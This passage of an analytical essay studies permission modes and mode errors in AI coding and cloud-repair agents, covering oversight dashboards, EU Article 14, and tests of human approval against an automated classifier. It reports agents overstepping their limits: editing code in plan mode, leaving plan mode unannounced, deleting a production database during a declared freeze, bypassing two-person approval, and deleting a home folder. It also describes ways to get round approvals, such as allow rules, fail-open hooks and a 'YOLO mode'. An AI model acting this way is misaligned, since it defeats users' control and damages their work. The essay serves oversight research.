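
The screen would then return, and participants could correct their answers with the status bar in view. Comparing the two sets of answers would separate people who had lost track of the mode from those who knew its name but not what it allows.

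The ten actions should include some for which the label is a poor guide, such as deleting a project file in accept edits. For auto mode, the researchers would have to fix the classifier's decisions beforehand, as Yan did, or ask participants how likely each action is to run. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) is a simpler precedent. It compared three agents: one that always needed approval to send a message, one that never did, and one that asked only when it detected sensitive information. The study examined privacy concerns and trust, but the same agents could be used to test prediction. The third should be the hardest to predict, since the user has to guess what it will recognize as sensitive.

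A single score would hide the more dangerous mistake, which is expecting the agent to stop when it will act without asking. A participant who answers "it will prompt me" to every question makes this mistake whenever an action runs unannounced, but never wrongly expects an action to run. The researchers should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately.

The same experiment could compare displays by showing one group the usual label and another a sentence such as "Can edit and delete project files without asking". If 30% of people with the label missed at least one unannounced action, and the sentence halved that share, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

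A laboratory test can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers choose when to ask and which modes to use. A company with many users could measure this by asking volunteers one question at most once a month and comparing each answer with the mode and permissions recorded at the time. A laboratory study would probably also miss rare errors, as the A320's test flights did, but enough answers from users would reveal them.

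## When an agent acts outside the mode on the screen

A user can read the status bar correctly and know from the documentation what the mode permits, and the agent may still do something the mode rules out. The autopilots and cruise controls described earlier did what their active modes required, even when their operators misunderstood them. But an AI agent's mode may consist partly of written instructions to a language model, and models don't always follow instructions.

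### Limits in software and limits in words

Armin Ronacher, a programmer who had hardly used Claude Code's plan mode, examined how it worked in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025). The agent's file-editing tools stayed available during planning, and the agent used one of them to write the plan. Ronacher had assumed that the tools became read-only. The main change was that the model received text stating that plan mode was active and that it must edit only the plan file, with reminders as the session went on. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. The agent could also enter plan mode without the user pressing a key.

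Ronacher normally ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, so a more restricted session might still have asked for approval before an edit. By November 2026, Claude Code blocked edits during planning in most but not all sessions.

In the earlier notation, *A* is the actual allowed set and *B* is the set the operator believes is in force. Let *I* be the set of actions that the model's instructions permit. In a fully enforced mode, *A* contains nothing outside *I*, so a model that disregards its instructions runs into an approval prompt or a refusal. In an instructed mode, some actions are in *A* but not in *I*, and only the model's compliance prevents them. An operator who reads "plan mode" will probably assume that only the actions in *I* are allowed, which makes *B* equal to *I*. As long as the model complies, nothing reveals that *A* is larger.

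A model that almost always follows the rule against editing can still break it during a long task. If it breaks the rule at one step in every 1,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden edit over 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real lapses may cluster in certain conversations, but a user who leaves an agent to plan for an hour is relying on it to follow the rule at every step.

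Instructions are still useful when software enforces the limits. In June 2026, developers discussed adding a plan mode to Docker's agent software. One of them, trungutt (2026), called the reminder to the model "the soft layer" and the filter that removes tools "the hard layer". A colleague had pointed out that taking away an agent's editing tools doesn't turn it into a planner. The colleague also doubted that the project's built-in tools carried the "read-only" label that the filter would use. Such a filter will let through a tool that changes files if someone has wrongly labeled it read-only.

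GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has moved from instructing the agent to plan first towards enforcing limits on what it can change in plan mode. GitHub (2026) introduced the mode in January, promising a structured plan "before writing any code". In July, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*, plan mode began to block built-in tools that would modify the project, so the agent could "no longer" edit files or run shell commands that change things. External tools, which users connect to the agent themselves, remained available. A later version, described in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.74* (2026), let the agent save planning files in the session's own folder but still blocked "clear file mutations" elsewhere.

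On 31 July, GitHub's *sync* (2026), an update to a beginners' course, stated that plan mode is read-only until the user approves. This is a fair description of the built-in tools, but a beginner who believes it would get *B* wrong if their agent has an external tool for changing a database.

### Edits made while planning

Copilot users had reported unwanted edits before the July change. One user selected plan mode and asked the agent to check whether a program's logs were reaching a server and explain what needed doing. The agent found a real fault, left plan mode without telling the user, and fixed it. By the time the user noticed, the change was in the project's main branch. In another report, a user replied to a finished plan by telling the agent to implement the feature. The agent did so, although its instructions were to suggest leaving plan mode first. This second complaint is weaker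 because most people would read the user's reply as permission.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have described similar problems on the company's forum. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a report about a February 2026 version, a user asked the agent to change the plan, but it changed the code instead while still in plan mode. Cursor staff replied that this was a known issue and that planning mode "sometimes ignores its limits". They had seen it with different models and setups, and thought a model was more likely to lose the constraint in a long conversation. They suggested starting a new chat or wording the request more explicitly, but the user tried both without success. Staff later confirmed the issue was still open, with no date for a fix.

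The model exceeded the limits, and the software did not block it. The staff's advice to start a fresh chat or write a clearer sentence also fits an instructed mode, since neither would change a limit that software enforces.

*Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* gives the clearest statement of what a user believed. The agent had suggested a heading for the plan, and the user answered "let's use it", meaning the agent should add the heading, but the agent carried out the whole plan. The user had expected plan mode to block edits until an explicit command such as "execute", and was surprised that edits were possible at all.

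Another Cursor user posted a reminder text that helps explain this. It told the model to work out what the user intended and, if the user wanted the plan carried out, to "go ahead and do so". The planning limits therefore lasted until the model decided that the user wanted them to end. A text editor's user can learn which key ends command mode, but no one can learn every sentence that a model might take as a command to start.

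Some attempts failed because a person stopped them. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, the agent tried to install software during planning, minutes after a warning about the same kind of violation. The user canceled the command, and the agent immediately tried to change a file with administrator rights.

The same symptom can also occur when the program fails to preserve the mode. Serge Matveenko reported that Cursor's agent tried to edit files after a correction to a plan. Staff suspected this kind of failure, in which case the model may have been following the instructions it had. A user watching the screen can't easily tell whether the model failed to follow its instructions or the mode ended without notice.

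### A switch without the user, and a menu that was wrong

*PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* describes a case in a November 2025 version of Cursor in which the mode itself apparently changed. The user returned to find that the agent had carried out a half-finished plan and created about 50 files. The user then had the agent investigate, and its analysis makes up most of the report. According to the analysis, a message telling the agent to implement the plan had appeared in its input, formatted as if the user had typed it. The user denied sending it. The agent favored the explanation that the tool for creating plans had marked this one as confirmed.

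An agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, because the model usually has access only to the conversation and not to the program that assembled it. This explanation also differs from the user's complaint, which mentioned deleted files and lost data, whereas the agent listed only additions. The staff reply supports the basic claim more strongly, because the team already knew that plans were starting without confirmation and was working on the problem.

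If the account is right, this was an indirect mode change in the dangerous direction. On returning, the user first asked how the session had got into agent mode, so the screen had probably shown the change correctly while the user was away. The user wanted a second confirmation before any plan starts, even after someone clicks the start button. That would help with accidental clicks, but not if the program can generate the confirmation itself.

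Even the mode is unclear in a report from the following month, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, probably by the same user. The agent deleted about 70 files from a project on two machines, and later killed running processes although the user had told it to run nothing. The user recovered the files on one machine. Both the user and the agent, in its own write-up, said the damage happened in plan mode, but the write-up ends by describing the session as "agent mode". Cursor staff asked for confirmation that the plan mode indicator had been on, and the thread closed without an answer.

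The reverse fault is easier to notice. In *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, the user had selected Agent, the mode in which Cursor's agent may edit files, but the model kept replying that it must not make any edits. Staff confirmed that a "desync" could occur between the menu and the instructions the model received. *Agent mode thinks its still in plan mode* and *"Plan mode is active"* describe the same symptom. In the first, it occurred after the user had clicked the button to build the plan.

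As one workaround, staff suggested typing "You are in Agent mode, edit the files directly", and they reported that this had worked for users. That suggests the software already allowed edits and only the model's instructions were preventing them. It also raises a concern about plan mode, because if a typed sentence can override the planning instructions when the user wants edits, an ambiguous sentence can override them when the user doesn't want any.

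### A freeze in words and a deleted home folder

Users also set limits in the chat that don't correspond to any mode in the menu. In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent had declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent still deleted the company's live production database, then reported having done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze", according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*.

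The paper describes the freeze as a constraint that the agent did not follow, although the word "active" makes it sound like a setting. The founder had imposed the freeze and so knew about it, but the paper doesn't record whether the founder expected the software to block changes or trusted the agent to obey. The repeated instructions suggest trust in the agent, or a growing lack of it, more than a belief that the software would block changes.

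Enforcement can also fail if the agent has the wrong permissions. The same paper describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, which was supposed to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

OpenAI's Codex deleted files without having to get past any such barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described an investigation into a handful of reports that the GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users ran Codex in full access mode, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted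 the personal folder by mistake.

Sottiaux's statement describes the settings but not what the users believed about them. A user who turned on full access for one task, forgot about it and left the agent unattended would have made a mode error, while one who chose full access for the work at hand would have knowingly taken a risk.

### Which cases are mode errors

One can sort the cases by comparing the mode the user believed was active, the mode on the screen, what the software allowed and what the model did.

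| Case | User believed | Screen showed | Software allowed | Model did | Mode error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: request to change the plan | Plan | Plan | Edits | Edited code | No |
| Cursor: "let's use it" | Plan | Plan when the user replied | Edits | Carried out the plan | No, but the user misunderstood the mode |
| Copilot: fault in the logs | Plan | Not known | Edits | Edited code | Yes, if the agent had left plan mode |
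| Cursor: user away from the desk | Plan | Probably Agent | Edits | Carried out the plan | Yes, if the account is right |
| Cursor: wrong menu | Agent | Agent | Probably edits | Only planned | Yes |
| Cursor: two machines | Plan | Not known | Deletions | Deleted files | Not known |
| Replit: freeze | Freeze | Not known | Deletions | Deleted a database | No sign of one |
| Codex: full access | Not known | Not known | Almost anything | Deleted a personal folder | Not known |

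A mode error requires a wrong belief about which mode is active. In the first case, the user knew which mode was active, and the screen showed it correctly. The user may have wrongly believed that software enforced the mode, but even a user who knew it didn't could have made the same reasonable request and got the same unwanted edits.

The user who wrote "let's use it" also named the mode correctly but was wrong about what would end it. That is a failure of mode awareness. A label like the one suggested for Claude Code, which shows that edits are not blocked, might have prevented it.

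The user who left the desk made an error of omission by not supervising the agent, although leaving it unsupervised would have been safe in plan mode. The term implies no blame; few people would stay to watch an agent they believed was waiting for them.

The incorrect menu caused the clearest mode error of all, although it did the least damage. The user asked the model to edit files, which the mode on the screen allowed but the mode in the model's instructions did not. Training the user could not have prevented this, and a larger indicator would still have shown the wrong mode. Cursor needs to generate the menu and the model's instructions from the same record of the mode.

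Enforcement would have stopped the edits in the first two cases, and a technical freeze would have protected Replit's database. Enforcement would not have protected the user who was away from the desk, because a program that switches to Agent by mistake also lifts the enforced limits. To prevent that, only the user's own input should be able to trigger the switch.

A mode error can occur without a fault in the software. One Copilot user who treated plan mode as a safety measure asked GitHub to make the agent return to it after each task. The agent was staying in autopilot, the mode it had used to carry out the plan, so it could act on the next request and change code before the user had reviewed anything. Caps lock causes the same kind of error when it stays on after the user has finished typing in capitals.

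Better records would settle more of these cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* drew on 695 incidents and found that incident reports rarely documented details such as approval requirements consistently enough to categorize.

### How common such failures are

The largest collection of users' accounts is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI model identified 6,623 instances, in 4,367 of the posts, of an agent departing from what its user expected. The paper sorts these instances into 23 categories, called MANDATE.

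The agent acted outside its assigned role or operating mode in 52 instances (0.8%), for example by making changes in plan mode. In another 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking for confirmation when it should have.

These figures are shares of complaints, not rates of occurrence. Calculating how often an agent leaves its mode would require knowing how many times agents worked in a restricted mode, including the times when nothing went wrong. People also choose what to post, and can't post about failures they never notice. In a check against human judgments, the AI model found only about two thirds of the failures, averaged across the categories.

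The 0.8% also leaves out some of the cases above by design. The classifier's instructions excluded product and interface bugs, so a post about Cursor's wrong menu might not count. An agent that broke a rule such as "ask before editing" would fall under violated instructions, which made up 13.0% of instances. The Replit freeze case would probably belong there too.

Complaints about agents failing to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of all complaints over the 18 months. The share may have fallen because models became better at following instructions, which would make instructed modes safer, or because other complaints increased. Complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose over the same period.

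Mittal and colleagues tested their categories on 73 experienced agent users, each of whom read scenarios for five categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (correlation 0.03). This is the best evidence against reading the 0.8% and 4.2% as measures of how often failures happen.

Participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Ratings of severity and noticeability had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories, and acting without needed confirmation was among the failures rated both severe and hard to notice. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure. They tended to rate failures as more severe and less noticeable, which could explain part of the correlation.

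The researchers also list "mode error" as the established research term for an agent acting outside its role. This usefully points readers to the aviation studies, but the term describes the reverse problem there. In those studies, the pilot is wrong about the mode and the autopilot follows it. In this category, the agent departs from a mode that the user may have understood correctly.

Asked what they would do differently, participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and more checking. One participant now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, in effect a homemade plan mode. The instruction may well reduce unwanted edits, but like the mode Ronacher found, it leaves the agent able to make them.

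## Dashboards for many agents with different permissions

A developer with one coding agent has one permission mode to keep track of, but a company may have dozens if it uses Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud services. Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services when it released the product to all customers in 2026.

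The agent does two main kinds of work. Under an incident response plan, it reacts to an alert, such as a server running out of memory. In a scheduled task, it does a routine job at set times, such as a nightly health check. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Run Modes*, each plan and task has its own mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes a repair and waits for a person to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the repair and reports it afterwards.

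### Two modes and four outcomes

The agent also needs access to the resources it must repair. It has its own identity in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and administrators give that identity rights over groups of resources, such as the servers and databases behind a website. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels of access. Reader lets the agent view resources, and Privileged also lets it change them. If the agent lacks the access it needs, it must ask an administrator to let it temporarily use theirs.

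The agent's mode and access together determine what happens when it tries to make a change, such as restarting a server. Microsoft listed the four combinations in March 2026.

| Run mode | Agent has the access it needs | Agent lacks the access |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Waits for approval, then acts | Waits for approval, then waits for an administrator to lend access |
| Autonomous | Acts at once | Waits for an administrator to lend access |

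A team that expects an Autonomous agent to restart a failed server at 3 a.m. may arrive at work to find the agent still waiting for an administrator. In the June version of the same table, Microsoft left out two combinations, including the only one in which the agent changes something without asking anyone.

The approval buttons are clearer than the mode names. The button reads "Approve action" when the agent already has the access it needs and "Grant permissions" when it needs to borrow some. But in what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the borrowed access for every operation in that task. An administrator who clicks "Grant permissions" to allow one command may be allowing several.

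Access can also change while the mode stays the same. Suppose an agent with Privileged access runs an Autonomous task on some web servers outside its scope. It asks an administrator before each restart, and the team comes to expect this. Then someone adds the servers to the agent's scope for an unrelated reason, and Azure automatically gives the agent its usual rights over them. The next night, the agent restarts a server without asking. The task's mode is still "Autonomous", but in the earlier notation, *A* (the actions that actually run without approval) has grown while *B* (what the team believes) has not.

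"Review" is also misleading, because it requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post messages to Teams and query outside data without approval, and an email to the wrong customer can be as hard to undo as a restart.

### Rules that outrank the mode

Customers can add other controls, and Microsoft ranks the run mode below all of them. The highest-ranked controls are hooks, which are small programs or instructions to an AI model that check an action before or after it runs. Rules that allow or deny particular tools, or require approval for them, rank second, and the approval settings of individual tools rank third.

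An "allow" rule lets a matching action run immediately, even in Review mode. Any user can add such a rule for a single conversation, but only administrators can press "Approve". If the system works as documented, an engineer who cannot approve a restart can add a rule that lets it run without approval, unless an administrator has banned that action everywhere.

An "ask" rule is even easier to misunderstand. It makes the agent wait in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the system approves the action automatically. An administrator who writes a rule to ask before every deployment will get no approval requests from a task in Autonomous mode. A hook that returns "ask" works differently and pauses the main agent in either mode.

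By default, an action goes ahead if the hook that should check it crashes. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that this "silently removes the guardrail" and recommends a stricter setting for security checks. The warning documents a form of the danger suggested by the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver, that a safeguard can stop working while everything appears normal.

A helper agent inherits the main agent's mode but not the hooks attached specifically to the main agent, so the two can be allowed to do different things under the same mode name. A helper also can't stop to ask a person, so if a hook requires it to ask before running a command, the system blocks the command.

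A colleague can even use another program to bypass approvals. Microsoft offers a tool for managing the agent through a separate AI assistant, and the tool's "YOLO mode" command starts an investigation and grants all pending approvals. The tool records these approvals for later audit, but the record doesn't warn an engineer who is watching the same agent and expects it to wait.

### How the defaults changed in 2026

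According to Microsoft, the agent used one of three modes for all its work in a 2025 preview. Microsoft also promised that year that the agent would, by default, never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. By March 2026, each plan and task had its own mode, and the defaults then changed again.

| Setting | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incident response plan | Review | Autonomous | Autonomous |
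| New scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Global mode of a new agent | Review, as an upper limit | Review, as a fallback | Review, as a fallback |

An engineer who learned the product in March would expect a new incident plan to wait for approval, but by June that expectation was wrong. The global mode had also changed its meaning while keeping its name and default. In March it capped what any plan or task could do, but by June it applied only to plans and tasks without their own mode.

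The March documentation was already inconsistent. A table showed that a global setting of Review restricted everything to Review. Just below it, Microsoft wrote that most teams left the global setting at Review and set selected triggers to Autonomous, which the table ruled out. Scheduled tasks also defaulted to Autonomous, which conflicted with the default limit.

By October, a narrow version of the limit applied. A standard user who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface can't choose a mode above the global one, but an administrator can. The check runs only when the task is created, so if an administrator later lowers the global mode to Review, existing Autonomous tasks stay Autonomous.

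Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents (those affecting live services) and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before giving it more autonomy. Yet new incident plans start in Autonomous mode, so customers who follow this advice have to change the default. In the form for editing a scheduled task, Microsoft puts the explanation of Autonomous mode's limits behind an information icon, where people in a hurry are unlikely to read it.

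The new default is less drastic than it looks because Microsoft gives agents only Reader access unless the customer grants more. A new agent running an Autonomous plan will therefore still ask an administrator before its first repair. The agent also refuses to run Azure delete commands. The change matters most to customers who gave their agent wide access while relying on Review to limit its actions. The same page recommends a third mode, ReadOnly, for agents that only monitor, but *Run Modes* lists only two modes.

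### One indicator for ten tasks

The agent's settings page shows its global mode, which can be "Review" even when all ten of a team's plans and tasks are set to Autonomous. The displayed setting is accurate, but an operator who assumes it applies to all the agent's work will be wrong about every plan and task.

No other single word would work either, because ten tasks, each with one of two modes and one of two levels of access, can be in 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The operator has to remember 20 facts, one mode and one level of access for each task. An operator who is right about each fact 95% of the time, independently, will be right about all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The 95% is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the hooks and rules, which can reverse any of the answers.

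A consistent policy would make each task's mode much easier to keep track of. If every task on live services is in Review and every other task is Autonomous, the operator can remember one rule and look up the exceptions. But someone has to keep the settings consistent, and several people can change them. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, standard users can create and edit scheduled tasks, and users with the separate "author" role can create and edit incident plans, though neither group can approve an action.

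The number of facts a dashboard must show is also growing. At its 2026 Ignite conference, Microsoft announced that its Azure SRE Agent could now investigate services on Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to *azure sre agent*, a Microsoft page of product announcements, each cloud still controls access to its own resources. Anthropic also splits up the controls on its platform for building agents, where developers can set approval rules for a whole set of tools or for one tool at a time.

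### What studies of several agents measured

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions. The most anyone had run side by side was eight, except for one person who had sent small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Ten arranged their windows so that they could check every session at a glance, but they still missed things, especially errors and questions from agents. One participant said of returning to another session, "it's stuck there".

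The researchers then built a dashboard with a card for each task. A card is blue while the agent runs, blinks yellow when the agent needs attention, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. It also shows which files the agent has touched and a one-line summary of its activity. The full system also included a planning tool and a log. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it.

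With it, participants completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. They said tracking the work took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Participants used all three parts together, so the study can't isolate the dashboard's effect. The tasks were also short, and the researchers were testing their own design.

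A blinking card solves the problem of an agent stopping unexpectedly, but it doesn't help when an agent continues past the point where its user expected it to stop. The cards have no field for permissions, so a blue card looks the same whether the agent may only edit files or may also delete them. Better progress displays could add to the risk if they lead people to run more agents, because each one brings another set of permissions to remember.

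Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers configured an agent's limits in advance, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as accepting code because it passed its tests. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The unwanted edits in Cursor show that this can be a mistake.

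Neither study reports testing whether people knew what their agents were allowed to do. Long and colleagues measured completed work and participants' own ratings, and Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers to describe their practices.

### A dashboard row for permissions

An oversight dashboard should show what each task can do next as well as what it is doing now. The row below is an untested proposal. In its invented example, Azure SRE Agent checks an online shop every night, and Ana and Ben are administrators. The row's fields are listed vertically, and the last column names a documented failure that each field is meant to prevent.

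| Field | What the operator sees | Failure behind the field |
|---|---|---|
| Can run now without approval | Restart or resize the web servers, send emails and Teams messages, read logs | Cursor showed "plan" while its software allowed edits |
| Will wait | Changes to the customer database, until an administrator lends access | Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues found agents stuck on unanswered questions |
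| Who or what set this | Mode: the default when Ana created the task. Access: automatic when Ben added the web servers to the agent's scope | The John S. McCain's crew did not know which station was steering |
| Since when | Mode: 3 September. Access: 2 December, 16:10 | The Royal Majesty sailed on estimated positions for about 33 hours |
| What could change it | An edit to the task, new access for the agent, an "allow" rule, a hook that changes or crashes | Degani did not expect his slowing car to hand control back to the cruise control |
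| Last change made without you | 2 December, 16:10: restarts no longer wait for an administrator | Turbulence knocked a 737's autopilot out of its mode, and neither pilot noticed |

The first field lists actions because the task's mode was Autonomous both before and after Ben's change. The last field matters most to an engineer who starts a shift at 18:00. Ben did not touch the nightly check and may not know it exists, but his change removed the step at which someone would have asked about a restart.

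The "will wait" field should include resources the agent can't reach, even though this makes the row longer. Microsoft has had trouble with such an omission. When customers chose which Azure subscriptions an agent could monitor, the list hid those they lacked the rights to add. Someone who expected 20 subscriptions might see five and, with no explanation, could not tell whether the cause was a fault or a missing permission.

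The program that decides whether an action runs should also generate the row. If the dashboard built the row from saved settings, it could show limits that differ from the real ones, as Cursor's menu did. Microsoft acknowledges such a mismatch in its portal, which can offer a button for an action that the server then refuses. That mistake is safe, but it would be unsafe to show "will wait" for an action the server allows without approval.

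Some entries can't be exact. If a hook asks an AI model to judge each command, no one can list in advance everything the model will allow, so the row should read "depends on an AI check". The dashboard also needs history that the system may not keep. For each repair, Microsoft's audit trail records the identity used, the action, the time, the trigger and the result, but the listed fields don't include the run mode or who last changed it.

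Ten full rows would contain 60 fields, too many to read at the start of a shift. The dashboard could group tasks with the same permissions and list first any that have gained permissions since the operator last looked. A notice of each change should stay on screen until the operator dismisses it, since pilots often miss mode changes that a display highlights only briefly. Even then, some people will dismiss it without reading it. Designers could test the dashboard by giving operators ten tasks, changing what the agent can access in one, and asking which actions would now run without approval.

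### Article 14 and the overseer's means

European law will require that some operators get better information. Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard the output.

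The duty was due to apply to many of these systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law. Most coding agents will probably fall outside both groups, but a cloud-repair agent could fall into the first if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

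Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. It doesn't mention modes or permissions, but a regulator could reasonably read the requirement as including what the system may currently do without approval. A provider could also argue that a manual, a log and a stop button are enough to comply. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can.

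Passi and Singh (2026) develop this objection in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that companies and policymakers often assume an approval button or a way to stop the agent is enough for oversight. In their view, a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about what the system can do, can see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without these, they argue, the overseer is mainly there to take the blame. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility, for example by giving overseers time, training and authority.

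Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers tested agents on routine scientific tasks. It can show how oversight fails but not how often. Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers and the paper with Mitchell, so the three works do not independently confirm one another. Still, the argument fits Azure SRE Agent well. The mode switch depends on someone knowing which of several controls will decide the outcome, and the approval button depends on the right person being there to press it.

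A better dashboard can meet only part of this need. Suppose the shop's database slows down at 3 a.m. and the engineer on call is a standard user. The agent's row correctly shows that it is waiting for an administrator to lend it access. The engineer can't lend that access, and if no administrator is on call, the database will stay slow until morning.

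## Asking before every action

An operator who has to approve everything an agent does has little need to know which mode it is in, so frequent approval can seem to solve the problem of mode errors. Under continuous confirmation, work continues only if the operator keeps approving it. An agent can request approval before each action, as Claude Code does before most actions in Manual mode. Or a system can periodically request confirmation that its current mode should continue, and stop if nobody responds. Vigilance devices on trains and hands-on-wheel reminders in cars work roughly like this.

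### What confirmation would prevent

If an agent asks before every action, the set of actions it may actually take without approval, *A*, is empty. No action can run without the operator being asked, no matter how wrong the operator's belief about that set, *B*, is. The operator in the earlier example, who went to a meeting believing that the agent was in research mode, would return to find an hour wasted and the first edit still waiting for approval, but no files changed.

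Asking about the mode corrects *B* without changing *A*. For example, the screen could show "The agent can edit files and run tests without asking. Continue?" every 30 minutes. An operator who thought the agent could only read files would discover the mistake within 30 minutes, or after 15 on average if it began at a random moment. If the operator had left, nobody would answer and the agent would stop. This shortens a mode error but doesn't prevent it, so the agent could still delete many files before the operator notices.

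Both designs depend on the operator reading the request. If the operator approves a command without reading it, the command runs as if it had been in *A*, except that the log shows a human decision.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic published a large test of this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

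The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only a tester or only the classifier blocked, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
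| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the 116 commands the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, reviewers would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains part of the drop. But people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

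The starting level is more worrying than the drop. Early in a session, before anyone had answered many prompts, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. Tiredness from the session can't be the main reason, although some testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

The artificial setting could make people look worse than they are. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and someone who notices a destructive command in a disposable environment may reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. Asking each tester afterwards what the command would have done could have separated those who missed the danger from those who didn't care. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than an ordinary-looking one aimed at the wrong folder.

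Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the agent, paid for the test, and used the finding to justify letting the agent work longer without interruption. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The test is good evidence that a classifier catches far more of the plainly dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do, though it is weak evidence that a developer guarding a live database would catch only 13.6%.

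The test also left out cases where users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they agreed to. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic examined real actions that the classifier had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

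Anthropic's data from real use agree with the test's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

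The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behavior, but pointed out that the classifier would still have missed 11% of the commands. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### Short and long sessions

The table shows what these rates would mean over a day's work, with expected numbers for 100 sessions. We assume that one action in 100 is dangerous, that people block 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, and that the classifier blocks 89% throughout. The one-in-100 rate is only an illustration, and real attention would fade gradually.

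| Actions per session | Dangerous actions in 100 sessions | Approved by a person | Allowed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 200 | 200 | 184 | 22 |

If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, every number after the first column would be a tenth as large, but people would still let through about eight times as many dangerous actions as the classifier.

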